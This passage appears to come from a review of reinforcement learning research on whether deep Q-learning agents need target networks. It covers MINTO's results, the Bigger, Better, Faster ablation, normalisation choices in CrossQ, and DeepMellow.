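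On 15 Atari games with five seeds each, MINTO raised DQN's area under the learning curve by about 18% with the standard network and 24% with a larger, normalised one. It also beat Double DQN and functional regularisation. For an agent that learns the whole distribution of returns, the gain was about 7%. In offline learning on 14 games, the gain was about 125% with the standard network and 20% with the larger one. Across 26 continuous-control tasks, MINTO learned faster on two groups. On the hard DeepMind Control tasks, it was level with one base agent and slightly worse than the other.

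Hendawy and colleagues attribute the gains to fresher estimates combined with less overestimation, but their comparison of ways to combine the two networks suggests that the gains come mainly from less overestimation. Averaging the two estimates, or choosing between them at random, also makes the labels fresher, but neither did better than DQN. Taking the higher estimate did worst, below using the online network alone. They acknowledge that in tasks with little noise, MINTO's rule of always taking the lower estimate can make the values too low and may discourage exploration.

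### Where removal still costs performance

Large networks seem to benefit most from a target network. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) built an agent that exceeds human scores on Atari after about two hours of play. It uses a 15-layer network with layers four times the usual width. They trained it with and without a softly updated target network, at 2 and 8 gradient steps per environment step. Vincent and colleagues cite this ablation and a similar one by Nauman and colleagues (2024) as evidence that large networks need a target network to keep their advantage over small ones.

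Normalisation narrows this gap but doesn't always close it. In experiments by Vincent and colleagues, the larger Atari network lost 8% without a target network despite having layer normalisation, and the same architecture lost 26% when it learned offline. The offline agent used a different loss, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the larger drop offline fits the theory, since an offline agent can't correct its labels by collecting new data.

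The best kind of normalisation also depends on the task. Batch normalisation is essential to CrossQ on robot tasks, but Gallici and colleagues and Vincent and colleagues both found that it can lower scores on Atari. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found the original CrossQ hard to tune even on robot tasks, in the DeepMind Control Suite. Adding weight normalisation, which controls the size of the weights as well as the features, made CrossQ stable enough to take more gradient steps per environment step.

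Two methods introduced without target networks did better in follow-up studies that added one. Vincent and colleagues give CrossQ as one example, citing a 2025 paper by Palenicek, Vogt and Peters. The other is DeepMellow, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning label with a smoother function. A target network can therefore still improve a method that is stable without one.
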